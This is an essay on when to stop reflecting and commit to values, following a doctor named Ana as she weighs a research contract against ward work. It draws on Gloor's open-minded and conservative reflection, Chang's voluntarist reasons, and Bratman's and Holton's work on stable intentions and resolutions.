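Ana's calculations assumed that her goal was either good for her or not, and that a check could show which. Unless the first assumption is true, a trial can't be right 80% of the time. Suppose she has done every check that seemed worth the time. The half-time post has fallen through, the two-year research contract is still on offer, and she is as torn as ever between discovery and her patients. She may need to reflect for longer, or there may be nothing left to find out.

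### Open-minded and conservative reflection

Gloor's *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes two strategies for working out what to value. Someone who reflects open-mindedly tries to learn as much as she can before forming convictions, and avoids favouring the views she already has. Someone who reflects conservatively protects some of her opinions from change, which turns them into convictions. Most people fall somewhere in between. For example, a person might be firmly convinced that she should be honest but open to almost any answer about her career.

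Even an open-minded person eventually has to start forming convictions if she wants an answer. Gloor thinks no single time to start is right for everyone. He argues for this by imagining very good conditions for reflection, in which you have a mansion by a lake, all the time you want, and a superintelligent AI adviser that can run simulations. You could find out what you would have valued if you had read two philosophers in the opposite order, or let a simulated copy of yourself make the final decision.

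You would still have to decide how to use all this. If you bring your friends, their values may sway you, but if you go alone, loneliness may distort your thinking. You might not trust the judgment of a copy of yourself with new emotions. With the outside world on pause, nobody needs your help, so you might care less about urgent causes than you would at home.

These decisions already require convictions. Gloor argues that if you are fit to form those convictions before you start reflecting, you may also be fit to form some about what matters. You may even be better at forming convictions about what matters, because people have far more experience with questions about kindness or fairness than with designing simulated lives. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, he adds that leaving everything to reflection is itself a stance, because it treats your better-informed self as an authority on what to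 value. Carlsmith, as we saw, denies that it has this authority.

The argument shows that nobody can avoid judgment calls, but some are safer than others. For example, deciding to hear both sides is usually better than deciding to hear neither. Gloor thinks both extremes are a bad idea for most people, and that there are strong reasons to be at least moderately open-minded.

### Values that reflection can't settle

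Given Carlsmith's argument, Ana's values may be under-defined, meaning that nothing about her determines which set of values is hers. If so, even ideal reflection might lead her to different confident answers under slightly different conditions, or leave her with no option that stood out.

Gloor compares this to wanting to be athletically fit. Training for a marathon and training for a 100-metre sprint produce different bodies, and studying the idea of fitness for longer won't show which is truly fit. An athlete can prefer one kind of fitness or be indifferent between them. Gloor thinks "doing good" similarly has several defensible interpretations, and "a worthwhile life" seems at least as vague.

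Ana may have no view on whether understanding kidneys is worth more than understanding livers, but often this doesn't matter because she doesn't have to choose. It matters more if her values don't settle whether to take the contract. Even then, Gloor sees a problem only if she would have reflected differently had she known this could happen. If she is putting off the decision because she assumes there must be an answer, she may be waiting for one that doesn't exist. But she isn't making a mistake if she knows there may be no answer and would still rather keep thinking.

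### The case for waiting

The best reason to put off forming convictions may be that people have so often been wrong. Intelligent and otherwise decent people have lived alongside slavery and seen nothing wrong with it. Unless moral thinking has now gone as far as it can, people today are probably missing something too. Science can also change how people understand their options. Gloor mentions research on pleasure and motivation, which could show someone that her idea of a good life relied on too simple a view of what motivates people.

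He also offers Jeremy Bentham as a counterexample. By the late eighteenth century, Bentham supported equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, and he was an early advocate for animals. So convictions well ahead of their time can be right. But we remember Bentham partly because he was right, and many of his contemporaries were presumably just as confident in worse views.

In a comment on Gloor's post, Wei Dai prefers to wait for technologies that would help people understand moral arguments better, and asks how a conviction formed today could survive a persuasive argument tomorrow unless the person holding it refused to listen. Gloor replies that a conviction is little more than an opinion you are very confident you will keep. You might still change your mind, though if this happens often, you were overconfident. He wants to avoid changing his mind for reasons he wouldn't endorse.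 He wouldn't much mind if a community pressured him into liking beetroot, but he would mind if it pressured him into changing his moral views.

Realists have another reason to wait, because they think there is an answer to find. Some people who doubt realism also act as if it were true, because they feel their choices would matter much less otherwise. Gloor thinks this makes sense for someone with no convictions, who loses nothing by looking longer. But someone who already has a conviction would have to set it aside, and he thinks this would be as great a loss as missing the true answer. In his view, that person cares about concrete things, such as the people they help, whether or not everyone else would come to agree.

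A realist needn't accept this, since someone can have a strong conviction about something worthless. But realism supports waiting only if waiting would help. Ana's two careers might be about equally worthwhile, or it might take her forty years to find out which is better.

### What should tip the balance

Ana has good reason to keep reflecting if she doesn't yet understand her options. Gloor suggests a demanding test: could you explain an opposing view so well that people who hold it would take you for one of them? One of the former doctors Ana met wishes he had stayed on the wards. If she can't explain why in terms he would accept, she shouldn't be confident that she would feel differently.

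Waiting also makes more sense when delay does little harm, when new evidence is likely soon, or when a mistake would hurt other people or animals. Suppose the research group tests treatments on mice. Many of the worst moral errors harmed those whose interests people had dismissed, so Ana should be slower to settle her view on using the mice than to decide which career she prefers. She can commit to understanding the disease while leaving the question about animals open, perhaps asking to work on hospital records in the meantime.

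Committing makes more sense when a question is urgent and new arguments probably won't settle it. Gloor's example is how much of your life to devote to other people. Your life has to go one way or another, and the difficulty doesn't come mainly from gaps in philosophical knowledge. Ana's choice is similar. She knows both jobs fairly well and is torn because she cares about both.

Some common reasons for waiting or committing are weaker than they look. If several answers are defensible, other people choosing differently doesn't show that Ana should wait. She may also feel unready only because she has never practised forming her own views. But she shouldn't commit just because she thinks a rational person must be able to rank everything.

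Ana has three days left and a job she can return to, so she has more reason to commit than to keep reflecting. She would have less reason to commit if she had never worked in a laboratory, or if leaving the ward would put her patients in danger.

### How a commitment could give you reasons

Chang (2013) argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that people can give themselves new reasons by committing to something. In her example, you are in an uncommitted relationship with Harry, who is sedated in hospital with a full bedpan. You think the nurses should deal with it. If you had committed to Harry, the same bedpan might strike you as a reason to empty it yourself.

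Chang's explanation is that you have willed Harry's interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to making up a word and deciding what it means. You don't have to promise Harry anything, and he doesn't have to know. Chang means her account to cover personal projects too, so Ana could make a patient's unexplained kidney decline a special reason for her to investigate.

You can create a reason this way only when your other reasons, which Chang calls given reasons, have run out. This can happen when neither option is better and they aren't exactly equal either. A commitment can then give you most reason to choose one of them. It can also happen when one option is better but there is no definite answer to how much better. In that case, a commitment can add weight to the worse option but can never make it the better choice. So a Mafioso can't make it right to shoot a rival in the kneecaps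 by committing to it. And if the ward really is better for Ana, committing to research won't change that.

In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) uses the same idea to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street while another has most reason to teach. She thinks people's own acts of will partly determine what they have most reason to do.

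It's hard to see how an act of will could give you a reason to do something. Chang herself denies that merely intending to do something gives you a reason to do it, and a critic may wonder why willing works any better. *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2019) argues that her account can't by itself explain how a commitment can be an act of will and still carry weight as a reason. The paper proposes that to commit is to hold yourself accountable, which puts you under an obligation to yourself that other considerations can outweigh. That fits how people who abandon a book say they have let themselves down. But if Ana owes it only to herself to carry on, it seems she could release herself from the obligation whenever she liked.

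Chang accepts that people can undo their commitments by an act of will, but points out that leaving can still have bad consequences, because others may have come to rely on you. If Ana takes the contract, her supervisor will plan experiments around her, and she will spend months learning techniques that are useless on a ward. Ana will have these ordinary reasons to carry on whether or not Chang is right about the will.

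### Is it just a coin toss?

A sceptic could say that if Ana's reasons have run out, she might as well toss a coin, and that calling the result a commitment only hides this. Chang replies that Ana can have good reasons to commit instead of tossing a coin. For example, it may be good for her to decide for herself what she has most reason to do, rather than leave it to chance. But Chang doesn't think any reason guides Ana to commit to research rather than the ward. She thinks asking for one makes no sense, just like asking why an invented word should mean one thing and not another.

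This concedes part of the sceptic's point, but the choice is still less random than a coin toss. According to a review of *The Reflective Life*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius distinguishes the contingent from the arbitrary when she defends the desire to live in a way that stands up to your own reflection. You might not have had that desire, so it is contingent, but it isn't arbitrary, because having it is part of being a reflective person. Something similar may be true of Ana. She could have committed to the ward instead, but her interest in the disease comes from three years of treating it, and it lasted through two weeks in the laboratory. She starts, as Frankfurt says everyone must, from things she already cares about, which a coin toss would ignore.

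The sceptic has a better case if Ana says her reasons have run out when she is only tired of looking. She can't rule out tiredness by how she feels. Suppose the hospital offered her a slightly higher salary. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra money would make the hospital the better choice. If she is still torn, they probably aren't exactly equal, but one could still be much better without her having worked out which.

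She would do better to ask again whether anything she could learn by Friday would decide the matter. If not, she can reasonably commit, as long as she doesn't later pretend that research was obviously the right choice. She should write down now how close the decision was, because people who wrote essays against their own opinions misremembered what they used to think.

### When to reconsider

People should normally leave their plans alone once they have committed, because a commitment doesn't help much if they reopen the question every week. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people need fairly stable plans because deliberating takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. For example, someone writing a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't abandon it at the first excuse.

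How they should respond to new information depends on what it is. Ana has to reconsider if she learns that the group has lost its funding and can't employ her, but she needn't if she learns of another reason to take the contract. The decision is harder when the news weakens the case for a plan without making it impossible. In Bratman's example, someone who has decided to go to the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than he expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

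In such cases, it can be sensible to stick with a plan you would change if you reconsidered it. Suppose six months into the contract, Ana hears about a slightly better project in another department. If she reconsidered, she would switch and save three weeks of work. But reconsidering and rearranging her plans would take five weeks, so she is better off carrying on.

People can't work out every time whether reconsidering is worthwhile without losing the time they are trying to save. Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits, and that it is reasonable to follow a habit of not reconsidering if it serves them well in the long run. But if they would obviously do better to change course, even after counting the time and effort of reconsidering, he thinks they have to reconsider unless they have a special reason to distrust their judgment.

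Temptation can give you such a reason. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), which Ginet summarises in a review, Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention combined with a second intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptations arrive. He points out that people who give in to temptation often change their minds first about what is best. After her third failed experiment, for example, Ana may sincerely believe that she always belonged on the ward.

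Holton thinks it is usually rational to keep a resolution if you have learned nothing new. Bratman disagrees about some cases. They discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire will pay you a fortune on Tuesday if on Monday you sincerely intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday that will make you ill. By Wednesday you will have the money and no reason to drink. Bratman thinks it would then be irrational to stick to your intention, while Holton seems less sure.

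Ginet suggests that the toxin case differs from ordinary temptation. When you resolve to resist a temptation, you already think that changing your mind later would be a mistake, whereas in the toxin case you already think it would be correct.

Ana can apply this to the changes of mind she expects. She would say now that deciding to leave in the week a journal rejects her paper would be a mistake, but that no longer caring what the experiments show would be a good reason to leave. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues against Holton that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Ana could talk herself out of her rule about when to reconsider, so it would help to give the rule to a friend.

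### Living by a goal

Tiberius thinks a wise person knows when not to reflect. According to the review, this is part of a virtue she calls attentional flexibility, which means being able to get absorbed in what you are doing. She also thinks people's experience should confirm their values, meaning that they find pursuing them rewarding. If Ana spends every experiment wondering whether experiments are worthwhile, she will do them badly and probably enjoy them less, so her experience will be worse evidence of whether they are worthwhile.

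In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius argues that people live well by succeeding at what they value while continuing to think that it matters. This takes some stability, but people can be too stable. Her example is Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment but has dedicated herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. Jane might do better in another art. Similarly, if Ana turns out to be bad at laboratory work, she may be able to keep her goal and find a different way to study the disease.

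Tiberius also doubts that each person has a single best life. She thinks there is a set of roughly equally good ones, which changes as people make choices. Someone might once have done equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but this is unlikely after twenty years of practising law. So Ana doesn't need to find the best possible life before she commits, and she can't assume that the same lives will still be open to her if she waits.

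### A provisional commitment

Ana can hold a commitment firmly most of the time and still be open to revising it if she decides in advance when she will reconsider it. She needs to set a period for pursuing the goal, a date for reviewing it, and a list of evidence that would lead her to review it sooner.

Suppose she takes the two-year contract. She could commit to trying to understand the disease for eighteen months, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for something to go wrong. During that time, she would work as if the question were settled and stop comparing each day with a day on the ward.

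She would reopen her decision early if the group stopped studying the disease, or if she found that the work was doing serious harm. She would also reopen it if she went three months without caring about the results, even though she was rested and understood the work. A rejected paper, a dull month or a former colleague's promotion wouldn't count.

At eighteen months, she would set aside two weekends to go through her notes with her friend and decide whether to continue. The date matters even if nothing has gone wrong. Chang distinguishes committing to a legal career from drifting into one because your family are all lawyers, and Ana could drift in the same way once research became familiar. Her values may also change. Next Big Idea Club's *What Do You Want Out of Life?*, a summary of a later book by Tiberius, describes working out what matters to you as a lifelong process.

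The details should depend on how easily she can go back. The table compares the two-year contract with a ten-year post for which the hospital won't hold her job.

| | Two-year contract, job held | Ten-year post, job not held |
|---|---|---|
| Period of pursuit | Eighteen months, so that it ends before the hospital's offer does | Several years once she has settled in, after more checking before she starts |
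| Evidence that reopens the question | A few months of clear signs that the goal doesn't suit her | Stronger evidence for leaving research, but not for changing projects |
| Date for review | Month eighteen | Once in the first year, while the hospital might still rehire her, then every few years |

If Ana can go back easily, she needs less evidence to justify leaving, but she may be tempted to reconsider too often. The fixed period protects her from that.

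Someone who can't easily reverse a commitment should do more of her checking before she makes it. Once leaving has become very hard, reviewing the original decision helps her little, and she would do better to review what she can still change, such as her project or her hours. But a choice may become harder to undo gradually, so the most useful review is the last one she can do before leaving becomes that hard.

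Refusing the contract would also be a commitment. Ana could commit to the ward for two years and arrange a review before she becomes too senior to retrain. Meanwhile, she could find out how much of the disease she can study from the hospital's records.
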